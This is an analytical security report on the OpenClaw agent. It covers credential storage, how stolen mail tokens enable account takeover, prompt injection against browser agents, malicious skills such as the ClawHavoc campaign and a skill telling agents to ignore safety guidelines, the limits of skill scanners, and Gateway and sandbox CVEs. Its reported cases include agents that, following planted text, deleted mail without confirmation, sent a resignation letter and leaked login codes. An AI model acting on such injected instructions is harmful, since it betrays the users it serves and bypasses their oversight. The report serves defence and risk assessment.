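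Restoring a backup can also undo part of a cleanup. According to Microsoft, a copy of OpenClaw's workspace folder preserves the agent's working state without its credentials, but a copy of the whole OpenClaw directory includes the tokens. If the user restores the full copy without having revoked those tokens, the agent goes back to using credentials that also work for the thief. The workspace copy is safer in this respect, though the agent's notes in it can still contain a planted instruction.

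### An illustration: one stolen mail token

In a hypothetical example, an attacker copies a credential that allows reading and sending mail. The only real detail is that a Google access token lasts one hour.

If the attacker has only the access token, it works for whatever remains of its hour. A theft at a random moment leaves 30 minutes on average and never more than 60. If the attacker also has the refresh token and nobody notices for 30 days, they can obtain one access token after another for

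30 × 24 = 720 hours

and the last of them may work for up to an hour after the user revokes the grant. The attacker's window is about 720 times the longest one with an access token alone, and 1,440 times the average one. This assumes that the provider doesn't rotate refresh tokens, since rotation might expose the theft at the agent's next run.

The ratio overstates the difference for mail already in the account. At ten messages a second, a program could copy 18,000 messages in half an hour, several years of correspondence for many people. In the remaining weeks, the attacker can read new mail as it arrives, follow a negotiation until an invoice is due, and act when the user is asleep or on holiday.

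Password resets don't need a month either, because the attacker can request them. They enter the victim's address on a website's "forgotten password" page, read the message that arrives, and follow the link. Depending on what the victim has registered under that address, this can open:

- online shops with saved cards and delivery addresses;
- social media accounts, from which the attacker can approach the victim's contacts;
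- cloud storage and code-hosting accounts, which may contain further keys and passwords;
- other mailboxes that use this one as their recovery address, and whatever depends on those;
- the account that controls a web domain, which lets the attacker redirect mail for every address at that domain.

Some services email a login link or code each time instead of using a password, so the attacker doesn't need to reset anything. A second factor that doesn't rely on email, such as a security key, blocks many of these takeovers, as long as the service still requires it after a password reset.

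If the token also permits sending mail, an attacker can request money from the victim's real address, and the recipient's mail system will find no forged sender. The attacker can also reply within an existing conversation, quoting details that only a participant should know.

Neither permission in this example lets the attacker trash or delete messages, so the reset messages stay in the inbox, where the victim may notice them. An attacker who stole the mail sorter's token could hide them by moving them to the trash. Revoking either token ends the attacker's access to the mailbox, but not to the accounts the attacker has already entered, and the victim has to recover each of those separately.

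None of these time limits applies when an attacker misuses the tokens through the agent itself. The agent renews its own access tokens, so a one-hour limit doesn't stop the attacker, and the attack can continue for as long as the agent runs and follows the planted instructions.

### What OpenClaw's storage protects against

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found in an early analysis that OpenClaw kept OAuth tokens, API keys and pairing credentials in unencrypted JSON files. It also warned that other users of the same computer might be able to read the folder containing them. OpenClaw has since moved its model logins into SQLite databases. An upgrade tool imports the old login files but keeps each original, renamed as a dated archive, so old logins may remain on the disk after an upgrade.

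The move to a database changed the format more than the protection. OpenClaw also has a shared secret store, where users can put keys for the agent's tasks. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's documentation stated that values in this store were not encrypted on disk. File permissions protect them by letting only the owner's account on the computer read them. The developers also recommend encrypting the whole disk of the machine that runs the Gateway.

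File permissions keep out other users of a shared computer, and disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while it is switched off. Neither stops a program, such as the agent, that runs under the owner's account while the computer is on. By default, the agent can run commands on the host without asking, so an injected instruction could make it open the database. OpenClaw's *Secrets* states that moving credentials out of the configuration does not prevent an agent with command access from reading files, and that only a sandbox can do that.

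Users can reduce what the agent finds by replacing keys in its configuration with "SecretRefs", which point to an environment variable, a file or an external password vault. OpenClaw's *Secrets management*, from May 2026, describes SecretRefs as optional for each credential and warns that leftover copies of keys in backups and old configuration files remain readable. SecretRefs also don't cover OAuth refresh tokens, which give a thief the longest access, because the runtime has to overwrite a refresh token whenever the provider issues a new one.

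Other design choices limit the number of copies of credentials. An agent without its own login reads the shared one without copying it into its own database. Normal copying between agents leaves out refresh tokens. On a Gateway shared by several people, the runtime loads a person's own account only for runs that use it.

The most ambitious protection is the secret egress proxy, a small program that outgoing requests pass through. It is off by default. When a user turns it on, commands the agent runs receive an encrypted placeholder instead of the real API key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key only when the request goes to a website the user has approved for that key, according to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*. If planted text tricks the agent into sending the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker can't use it elsewhere.

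This is a good defence against theft, with some gaps. It covers commands that run directly on the Gateway's host but not those in a sandbox. An approved website could also include the key in its reply, where the agent would see it. The token that gog uses for Gmail is normally in the operating system's keyring, outside this store. More fundamentally, the developers acknowledge that the proxy does not prevent "misuse of an authorized service". An agent allowed to send requests to a mail provider can send harmful ones without seeing the key.

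Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that OpenClaw's guided setup now searches the computer for AI accounts the user already has, including API keys and ChatGPT and Claude logins from other programs, and checks that the chosen one works before saving it. This makes installation easier, but it also means that an agent that reads mail from strangers can end up using a login the user created for a coding tool. The same release keeps an unencrypted snapshot of a conversation in the browser profile so that the app starts faster. Anyone searching a compromised machine for exposed secrets therefore has to look beyond OpenClaw's own folder.

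### Agents inside a logged-in browser

A browser agent can open any account that its browser profile is logged in to, such as a mail service, a shop or an employer's personnel system. An OAuth token for reading mail doesn't let the agent change the account's settings, but a browser session often does. The agent may be able to set up automatic forwarding, download an archive or approve an outside app, unless the site asks for the password again. A password manager that fills in logins can also give the agent access to sites where the user isn't logged in.

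Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's pages, so a malicious forum post can't give an attacker access to the reader's mailbox. An agent weakens this separation because it can read the post in one tab and then act on the mailbox in another. The attacker doesn't need the session cookie, so techniques that tie a cookie to one device, which Google has been developing for Chrome, would not stop the attack.

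By default, OpenClaw uses a separate browser profile, which contains no sessions until somebody logs in there. The mail sorter doesn't need a browser. Palo Alto Networks wrote in January that OpenClaw needs the user's passwords, browser history and cookies to function as designed, which overstates what the current software requires.

OpenClaw can also take over the user's everyday Chrome browser in two ways. One uses Chrome's debugging feature and requires someone at the computer to accept a prompt the first time. The other uses a browser extension, needs no such prompt, and works when the user is away and giving orders from a phone. For a new connection to a personal browser, OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* recommends giving the extension access to all ordinary tabs, but says users can restrict it to a selected group. However, the same guidance advises against using the everyday profile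 and suggests turning off password managers and browser sync in the agent's profile.

In July 2025, researchers at Brave tested Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail session, and posted the address and code in a reply on Reddit. An attacker could then have taken over the Perplexity account. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had a commercial reason to publish, but it described the steps in enough detail for others to check. The test showed that the attack could work, but Brave did not report a success rate.

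Anthropic published attack success rates for its Claude extension for Chrome in August 2025, when it began a limited trial of the extension. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email claimed the user had to delete messages for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking for confirmation. The safeguards included blocking some categories of website, such as financial services, and asking the user before actions such as purchases.

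OpenAI trained a model to search for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. In December 2025, it described an attack the model had found, in which a planted email caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user asked it to write an out-of-office reply. OpenAI said it had strengthened the agent against such attacks but did not expect prompt injection to ever be completely solved. It advised users to keep the agent logged out when a task doesn't need an account.

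Anthropic's 2026 models resist such attacks much better, but the browser tests measure only how often attacks succeed. How much a successful attack can reach depends on which accounts the browser is signed in to. An agent comparing train times, for example, doesn't need to be signed in to the user's email.

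## How dangerous are the skills that agents download?

An attacker can target the mail-sorting agent by sending it a newsletter with hidden instructions, or by publishing a skill and waiting for the user to install it. The skill is more dangerous because the agent is supposed to follow its instructions, whereas it is only supposed to sort the newsletter, and because any program that comes with the skill normally runs with the user's permissions.

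### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which gives a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. The runtime loads the full instructions only when a request matches the description, and the agent then runs any scripts the instructions call for.

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with the ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024. Those plugins ran on their providers' servers, could perform only a declared list of operations, and had to pass a review before publication. A skill often runs on the user's computer, and the standard doesn't limit it to a declared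 list of operations. Writing a skill takes no programming, which makes the format attractive to both honest authors and attackers.

A skill's instructions can do as much harm as its scripts because the agent carries them out with its own tools. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a stock-analysis skill whose text routed every query through a relay server. Whoever ran that server could read the user's queries and alter the answers. The whole attack was a single line of settings, so the skill didn't need to run a suspicious program or open a private file.

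Many defences against indirect prompt injection rely on separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. Etteib and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for skills, because skills consist entirely of instructions. A malicious instruction to install a helper program looks much like the legitimate setup steps around it.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled 632 uses of attack techniques in 157 malicious skills. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in the text file SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in program code. These figures somewhat overstate the harm done by text alone, because an instruction to download and run a program counts as text even though the program does the damage.

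### From the registry to the mailbox

Microsoft's researchers describe five steps by which a malicious skill could take control of an agent. They present these steps as a plausible scenario rather than a record of one attack, but other researchers have found real skills that carry out the later steps. Suppose the mail sorter's owner looks for a skill that would let it handle calendar invitations too.

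1. Distribution. The attacker publishes a skill on ClawHub and promotes it in community channels, or waits for people to find it by searching.
2. Installation. The user installs the skill, or the agent does so because the skill seems relevant to its task. Some deployments let the agent complete the installation without anyone's approval.
3. Access to saved state. The skill can now reach tokens, cached credentials, settings and transcripts, as well as the files whose text affects later runs. The security firm Koi (2026) found a fake weather skill called rankaj that stopped at this step. It read the agent's configuration file and sent the contents to an outside address.
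4. Reuse of privileges. The attacker acts through the services' ordinary interfaces, as in the token misuse described earlier. One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, called simply "email", secretly copied every message to an attacker.
5. Persistence. The attacker changes the configuration so that control outlasts the skill. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe a skill that added a command to the settings of Claude Code. Every later session then fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

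Deleting a malicious skill does not undo the changes it made after installation. Some ClawHub skills that posed as automatic updaters set up a scheduled job. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, this job kept the connection to the attacker's server open after the user removed the skill. The user therefore also has to check for new scheduled jobs and changed settings, and revoke any credentials the skill could have read.

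### Skills that give bad advice

A skill can do harm without ordering the agent to do anything. *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that instead describe harmful actions as good practice. OpenClaw lets a skill add guidance files to the model's input when the agent starts, before the user has asked for anything. The researchers found 134 popular, legitimate skills on ClawHub that hook into the agent's start-up and other events in this way, including one with 221,000 downloads.

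One harmful skill described .git folders, which hold the saved history of a programming project, as clutter that is safe to remove. Nothing happened until the user asked the agent to free disk space, and the agent then deleted the folders. Another skill redefined a "safe backup", so when the user asked for help moving to a new computer, the agent collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and project secrets in a single archive.

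The researchers built 26 such skills and installed them in a March 2026 version of OpenClaw, on a simulated software developer's computer with fake credentials. They tested each skill with two vaguely worded requests on six models, for a total of 312 runs. The attacks' success rate ranged from 16.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 64.2% on DeepSeek V3.2.

These rates combine outcomes of very different seriousness. For ten of the skills, an attack counted as successful if the agent carried out a harmful action, such as copying credentials. For eight others, the agent only had to recommend something unsafe, and for the last eight, it only had to insert an advertisement or similar content. The figures of 16.0% and 64.2% are presumably averages over categories of attack, since neither matches a whole number of the 52 runs each model had. The paper's introduction gives a different maximum, 89%.

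The control test was also weak. The researchers ran the requests without the harmful guidance on only one model, an earlier DeepSeek, and even then the success rate for lasting changes to the system was 0.5. The study is good evidence that agents can act on planted advice, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

According to *Trojan's Whisper*, 94% of the skills evaded existing scanners. That rate is less surprising given that the researchers had a language model revise each skill until a simulated security reviewer found nothing wrong with it, though a real attacker could do the same. One commercial scanner gave the ten most dangerous skills an average risk score of 19.75 out of 100, but gave a legitimate "self-improvement" skill 100. The scanner had a reason to flag that skill, which does modify the system, but a user who relied on the scores would have considered it riskier than the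 ten dangerous ones.

### ClawHavoc

Most of the malicious skills researchers have found on public registries are much cruder. In February 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation with a "prerequisites" section that said the skill needed a helper program. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which kept automatic virus scanners from looking inside. Mac users had to copy a command from a web page into the terminal. The command installed Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that its makers offer on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, chat sessions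 and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Either the user or the agent could carry out the fake setup step. Once the malware was running, it could take the agent's credentials and everything else on the computer without using the agent.

The attackers chose disguises that would appeal to particular users. Koi counted 111 malicious skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 posing as YouTube utilities and 29 whose names were misspellings or variants of ClawHub's own. Another 17 claimed to connect the agent to Gmail, Calendar and other Google services, the kind of skill the owner of the mail sorter would have searched for.

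Rankaj was one of six malicious skills outside the campaign. Two others worked as advertised but had a backdoor among hundreds of lines of normal code. It opened when the agent ran an ordinary search, so inspecting the installation steps would not have revealed it. The remaining three used a fake login tool, whose Mac version came from the same server address as ClawHavoc's malware.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Later reports give other totals. Guo and colleagues cite a count of 1,184 malicious skills from the Chinese security firm Antiy. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March statement by Cisco that the campaign had planted over 800, or roughly 20% of the registry. But 800 is 20% of 4,000,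 so Cisco's percentage seems to be based on an earlier, smaller size of ClawHub.

Koi sells protection against malicious software from online marketplaces, and its report introduced the company's own scanner. However, Koi also published the names of all 341 skills, so other researchers could check them.

### A few accounts

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and had two experienced researchers review each one. The skills came from 50 accounts, but two accounts published 569 of them (81%). A fake prerequisite delivered the attack in 607 skills (86.3%). About a third of the skills (247) targeted cryptocurrency.

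The collection method explains part of this concentration. The researchers started from publicly reported skills and looked for others by the same accounts, so they would have found large campaigns more completely than isolated attacks. But Liu and colleagues searched two other registries without starting from known accounts, and still traced 54.1% of the malicious skills they found to one actor, who impersonated well-known brands.

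Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent's own instructions or goals, a kind of attack with no real counterpart in older malware. One tried to rewrite the agent's purpose so that it would collect other agents' system prompts and spread the attacker's project to them. Another began its instructions with a policy forbidding the agent to explain its actions.

### Cisco's scan of one popular skill

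ClawHavoc relied on a large number of skills, but a single skill can reach many users if it ranks high enough. Cisco's researchers Chang, Narajala and Habler examined a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which somebody had artificially pushed to first place in the registry. Their scanner produced nine findings, two critical and five high severity.

The skill instructed the agent to run a command that silently sent data to a server controlled by the skill's author. It also contained a prompt injection meant to make the agent ignore its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. These were the two critical findings. The high-severity findings included further commands embedded in the skill's workflow and a malicious payload in one of its files.

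The nine findings are therefore scanner warnings and don't represent nine separate ways of attacking the user. The scan shows that a top-ranked skill could be malware, so popularity is poor evidence of safety. Cisco picked this skill, so the result doesn't indicate how common such skills are. Chang and colleagues used the example to introduce Cisco's own Skill Scanner, but the scanner is open source, so anyone can run it on the same files.

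### Why 12% and 0.16% can both be right

Koi found that about one skill in eight was malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630. Other studies found rates between these two or lower than both.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious skills found |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, February 2026 | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | 76 (1.9%) |
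| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 sampled from SkillsMP, February 2026 | 83 (0.49%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 157 (0.16%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 on LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh, 2026 | 131 (0.10%) |

The share of malicious skills varies greatly by registry. ClawHub serves OpenClaw users, and the ClawHavoc attackers uploaded large numbers of malicious skills to it. Liu and colleagues searched skills.rest and SkillsMP, which list skills from public code repositories and mainly serve users of coding agents. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's count falls to 6 malicious skills out of 2,522, or 0.24%. The ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two studies.

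The share of malicious skills in a registry changes as the registry grows and removes reported skills. Etteib and colleagues examined ClawHub after it had grown to more than 30,000 skills, and confirmed 48 as malicious, or 0.16%. That rate is 75 times lower than the earlier one, but some of the difference may come from their different method. Still, a user who searched the registry during ClawHavoc faced a much higher risk than one who searched it after the removals.

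The studies also define "malicious" differently. Koi could count a skill when it recognised the campaign's fake prerequisite. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved while they were watching and two researchers agreed that the behaviour was intentional. They searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They then ran these in sealed-off containers with fake credentials as bait, and 762 showed some sign of misbehaviour. The two researchers confirmed 157 of those as malicious. Many of the others were legitimate security tools that behave in similar ways.

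This method produces few false accusations but misses some attacks, so 0.16% is a minimum. The researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were missed attacks, which suggests about 80 more among all the candidates. A further 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test run, which lasted at most 60 seconds. Some of those may be harmless, but if all of them were malicious, the malicious share would be about 4%, not counting attacks that the first search overlooked.

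Even on the same registry, the method can change the result. Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills among the 73,193 they collected from SkillsMP in January, or 0.19%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, drew a random sample from SkillsMP in February and found that 0.49% of the skills were malicious. They ran skills by hand over several turns, which could bring out behaviour that a short automatic test misses. Their sample also included older versions of the registry's contents.

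These percentages don't measure the chance that a particular user installs malware, because most skills in a catalogue have few users and an attacker can fake popularity. The number of installations is a better measure of exposure than the number of skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone stopped it.

### A careless skill is not a malicious one

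A January 2026 analysis of 31,132 skills found that 26.1% contain at least one vulnerability, a figure that is often cited. Some of the researchers who did the analysis later confirmed the 157 malicious skills. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, such as a skill asking for more permissions than it needs. Liu and colleagues say that the earlier analysis flagged risky patterns and could not separate an attacker's intent from a developer's mistake, so the figure does not show that a quarter of skills are malicious.

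Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills for ways they could leak credentials and found problems in 520, or 3.1%. Of these, 437 were vulnerable through carelessness, about five times as many as the 83 that were malicious.

The most common mistake was debug logging, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 vulnerability issues (73.5%) that Chen and colleagues found. Programmers often have a script print the values it is using, including an API key, to see what went wrong. In an ordinary program, the key appears on the programmer's own screen, but an agent runtime adds the printed output to the model's input, where the key may remain for the rest of the conversation. Someone who can question the agent, or plant instructions in something it reads, may then be able to extract the key.

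Another 107 skills contained credentials that their developers had written directly into the files. Those credentials usually belong to the developer rather than the user, but anyone who downloads the skill can read them. The researchers found that credentials deleted from the original skills persisted in more than 50 independent copies. Revoking a credential would make it useless in every copy.

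How the mail sorter's user should respond depends on whether a skill is malicious or careless. A user who has installed a malicious skill should assume that an attacker has the mailbox token, whereas a careless skill may have left the token in a transcript that nobody else has read. In tests with mock credentials, 89.6% of the 520 affected skills exposed a credential in a way that someone could exploit, but this doesn't mean that anyone had done so.

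### How the scanners work

A scanner can check a skill before the user installs it. The simplest scanners search the skill's files for known bad addresses, programs or patterns, such as a command that downloads code and immediately runs it. Others also give the skill to a language model, which compares what the skill does with its description. Cisco's Skill Scanner can use both methods and also send files to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks them with many antivirus engines.

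After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills automatically with VirusTotal and its own scanning system, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills it marked as malicious. In June it announced a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA. OpenClaw says that every skill now comes with a Skill Card describing what it does and where it came from, and that NVIDIA's SkillSpector scans each skill for hidden instructions and other risks. ClawScan has since added AIG, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent.

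Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners, some in more than one configuration, on their benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The table gives the results for some of the best-known products.

| Scanner | Malicious skills it flagged | Harmless skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
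| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard (AIG) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that find most of the malicious skills also raise many false alarms. A useful skill may have good reasons to install a program, run commands or ask for a token, so a language model can't treat these as proof of an attack. VirusTotal avoids this problem by looking for recognisable malware, but misses attacks that consist of plausible instructions.

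Most scanners had the most trouble detecting attacks made through text. Cisco's scanner with a language model detected 96.5% of the skills that attacked through code, 83.1% of those that relied on prompt injection, and only 32.1% of those meant to put biased or false content into the agent's answers. *Trojan's Whisper* used similar attacks, which helps explain why so many of its skills went undetected.

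### What the benchmark numbers mean in practice

The percentage of false alarms matters a great deal when malicious skills are rare. If a share π of all skills is malicious, and a scanner flags a share r of the malicious skills and a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, of which 16 (0.16%) are malicious, Cisco's scanner with a language model would catch about 15 of the 16. It would also flag about 3,660 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in 250 would be correct. VirusTotal would flag only about ten harmless skills, but it would catch just three or four of the malicious ones. If 12% of the skills were malicious, the share Koi found during ClawHavoc, about one in four of the Cisco scanner's alarms would be correct.

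A registry that blocked every skill flagged by the more sensitive scanner would block more than a third of its harmless skills. If it received 500 new skills a day and had people review the flagged ones instead, they would have to examine roughly 180 false alarms daily. Both estimates assume that the benchmark's rates hold for an ordinary catalogue, and there are reasons to doubt that.

Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. These had already passed the registry's checks, which included VirusTotal, so VirusTotal was unlikely to flag many of them. Popular skills may also do more complicated things than average ones, which could raise the other scanners' false-alarm rates.

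The malicious skills are an unusual mixture too. A language model generated 3,214 of them so that the benchmark would cover many kinds of attack, and the other 703 are real skills from ClawHub. VirusTotal detected 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the real ones, while AI-Infra-Guard detected 86.6% of them all and 74.0% of the real ones. VirusTotal did better on the real skills because most of them delivered recognisable malware. It detected only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole credentials in other ways.

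Etteib and colleagues got much worse results for Cisco's scanner, which found 10 of the 65 malicious skills they tested (15%). SkillSpector, which ClawHub now uses, found 13 (20%). Both raised almost no false alarms. The researchers' own detector found 62, but it also flagged 7 of the 13 harmless skills in the test. It had an advantage because they drew the sample from skills flagged in their own marketplace scan. They describe Cisco's scanner as searching for keywords and patterns, so it is probably fairer to compare its 15% with the 35.6% it achieved without a language model in the larger benchmark.

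Newer detectors have improved somewhat. SkillLite, which Ou and colleagues designed to run with small language models on a user's own hardware, reached an F1 score of 0.905 on MalSkillBench, compared with 0.886 for the best scanner that Guo and colleagues tested. F1 combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On a separate benchmark of skills that researchers had confirmed as malicious from their behaviour, SkillLite scored lower, at 0.807.

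### Skills that passed ClawHub's checks

Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that remained available on ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five. Five is too few to estimate how many got through, and Unit 42 did not report how many skills it searched, but the cases show how the checks failed.

On 17 May, an account published two of the skills, which posed as assistants for financial traders. They used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, but with a new server and new malware. ClawHub's automatic checks passed one skill and gave no verdict on the other. VirusTotal's good results on real skills therefore need qualifying, because antivirus companies had had months to study many of them, and an attacker can reuse a well-known trick with a program that no scanner recognises yet.

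A third skill had its malicious command at the top of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip very large files. The security firm JFrog exposed the skill in March, but the file still had a clean VirusTotal result in mid-May.

The remaining two didn't deliver malware, so an antivirus engine would have found little to recognise in either. One gave financial advice, but it first fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and instructed the agent to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token, which let the publisher buy at the lowest price before the agents received any tokens.

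ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells products against such threats and now lists a Koi product among them, so the two firms' commercial interests in these reports aren't independent.

The financial adviser also shows a limit of any check before installation, because its publisher could change the list of products at any time without changing the skill. The same was true of ClawHavoc skills that sent users to an outside web page for the setup command, which the attacker could replace after the skill had passed a scan.

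## How secure is the agent software itself?

OpenClaw has had hundreds of ordinary software flaws, and some of them let strangers take control of an agent without deceiving the model. An attacker who hides instructions in a newsletter or publishes a hostile skill relies instead on a mistake by the model or the user, while the runtime works as its developers intended.

When developers accept a report of such a flaw, they usually publish a security advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and names the version that fixes it. Many flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a CVSS score, which rates their severity from 0 to 10. OpenClaw's version numbers begin with the year and month, so version 2026.1.29 dates from January 2026.

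### A web page that takes over a local agent

OpenClaw users can manage their agent through a browser control page that connects to the Gateway and authenticates with a stored token. Before version 2026.1.29, a link could set which gateway the page connected to. The page connected immediately and sent the token, so if a user opened a link that named an attacker's server, the attacker received the token. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the flaw also affected Gateways that accept connections only from the computer they run on.

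An attacker elsewhere on the internet can't reach such a Gateway, even with the token, but the user's browser can. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), from the security firm depthfirst, explains how a researcher at the firm used the browser to connect. The browser's usual separation between websites doesn't fully cover WebSocket connections, the kind the Gateway uses, so the receiving program has to check which site is connecting. OpenClaw didn't check, so a page on the attacker's site could reach the Gateway from inside the user's computer.

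The attack only required the user to visit a web page. The stolen token carried administrator rights, and the researcher used it to switch off the confirmation prompt for dangerous commands, move command execution out of the sandbox, and run a harmless command on the host. Anyone with the token could change the sandbox's settings, so the attack didn't require a flaw in the sandbox.

The fix made the control page require the user's confirmation before connecting to a new gateway. The American cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) and noted that a working demonstration existed. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* told users there was no confirmed widespread exploitation. depthfirst sells the code-analysis product that flagged the flaw, but a second person had independently reported the same bug.

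In February, according to depthfirst, OpenClaw asked users by default before it ran dangerous commands. By September, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* described running commands without asking as the default for a trusted operator, and called this "intentional UX". An attacker who takes over a Gateway with today's defaults therefore has one fewer protection to switch off.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* describes another way for a website to take over a local agent, also found in February. Version 2026.3.11 fixed a third, similar flaw in March, according to the newsletter SOUL.md's *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026). That flaw affected only Gateways that relied on a proxy, a program that relays requests, to identify their users.

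The *OpenClaw Security Report*, by the security firm CertiK, found that several of these attacks exploited the Gateway's treatment of a connection from the local network as proof of identity. That is a poor test on a computer with a web browser, because the browser runs code from every site the user visits.

### Checking one file and opening another

A sandbox is supposed to limit the damage when an agent follows planted instructions. It might, for example, let the mail sorter write only to its notes folder. To enforce such limits, OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw can use, first checked that a file was in a permitted folder and then opened the file.

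After OpenShell approved a harmless file but before it opened it, a fast enough attacker could replace the file with a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another file. OpenShell would then open that other file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* describes two such flaws, from a group of four called Claw Chain. CVE-2026-44113 let an attacker read files outside the sandbox, such as stored credentials. CVE-2026-44112 let an attacker write files outside the sandbox, and so change the agent's configuration or plant a program.

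A third flaw, CVE-2026-44115, affected users who restrict the agent to a list of approved commands. OpenClaw inspected the text of each command, but the command line could insert stored values, such as API keys, after the inspection. Cyera rated this flaw 8.8. The fourth, which it rated 7.8, involved a program falsely claiming to act for the owner.

Cyera reported all four flaws on 22 April 2026, and the maintainers published advisories and merged fixes the next day. Version 2026.4.22 fixes both sandbox flaws.

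The severity of the write flaw depends heavily on who scores it. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root* (2026) gives it 5.3, or medium. The security firm VulnCheck, which issued the CVE number, first used the same score. On 13 May the score in the CVE record rose to 9.6, or critical, according to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026). Nobody had found a new flaw. Three of the judgements that go into the score had changed, and the standard CVSS 3.1 formula gives the effect of each:

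| Judgement, added to those above it | Score |
|---|---|
| The attack is difficult, and the damage is limited to altered files within the vulnerable component | 5.3 |
| The attack is easy | 6.5 |
| The damage extends beyond the vulnerable component | 7.7 |
| The attacker can also make the system unavailable | 9.6 |

The third judgement is hard to dispute, since the flaw lets an attacker escape a sandbox. The ease of the attack is more debatable, because the attacker has to swap the file at the right moment but may be able to try many times. The read flaw has a similar gap, with 7.7 from Cyera and 5.3 in the advisory that GitLab reproduces. On the newer version 4.0 of the scale, the write flaw went from 6.0 to 8.4, which counts as high rather than critical.

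None of these numbers measures how likely an attack is. CISA recorded no exploitation of the write flaw as of 7 May, and OpenCVE lists the estimated probability of exploitation as below 1%. To use the flaw, an attacker must already be running code inside the sandbox, for example through a malicious skill or an injected instruction. Most importantly, OpenClaw's sandboxing is off by default, and an agent without a sandbox can already write to any file its user can. The flaw therefore mattered to users who had turned sandboxing on, and it could reduce their protection to roughly the default level.

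Other parts of OpenClaw have also had mismatches between what the program checks and what it then does. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) describes one in script approval. OpenClaw checked that the user had approved a script, but not that its contents were still the same, so an attacker could replace them after the approval.

### Permission checks that accept the wrong caller

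Affected versions of OpenClaw could identify authorized Telegram users by their usernames, which people can change and reuse, instead of their permanent numeric IDs, according to an advisory listed by GitLab. Suppose the mail sorter's owner put their own username on the list of people it may obey, then changed their username on Telegram. If a stranger registered the old one, the agent would accept the stranger's orders.

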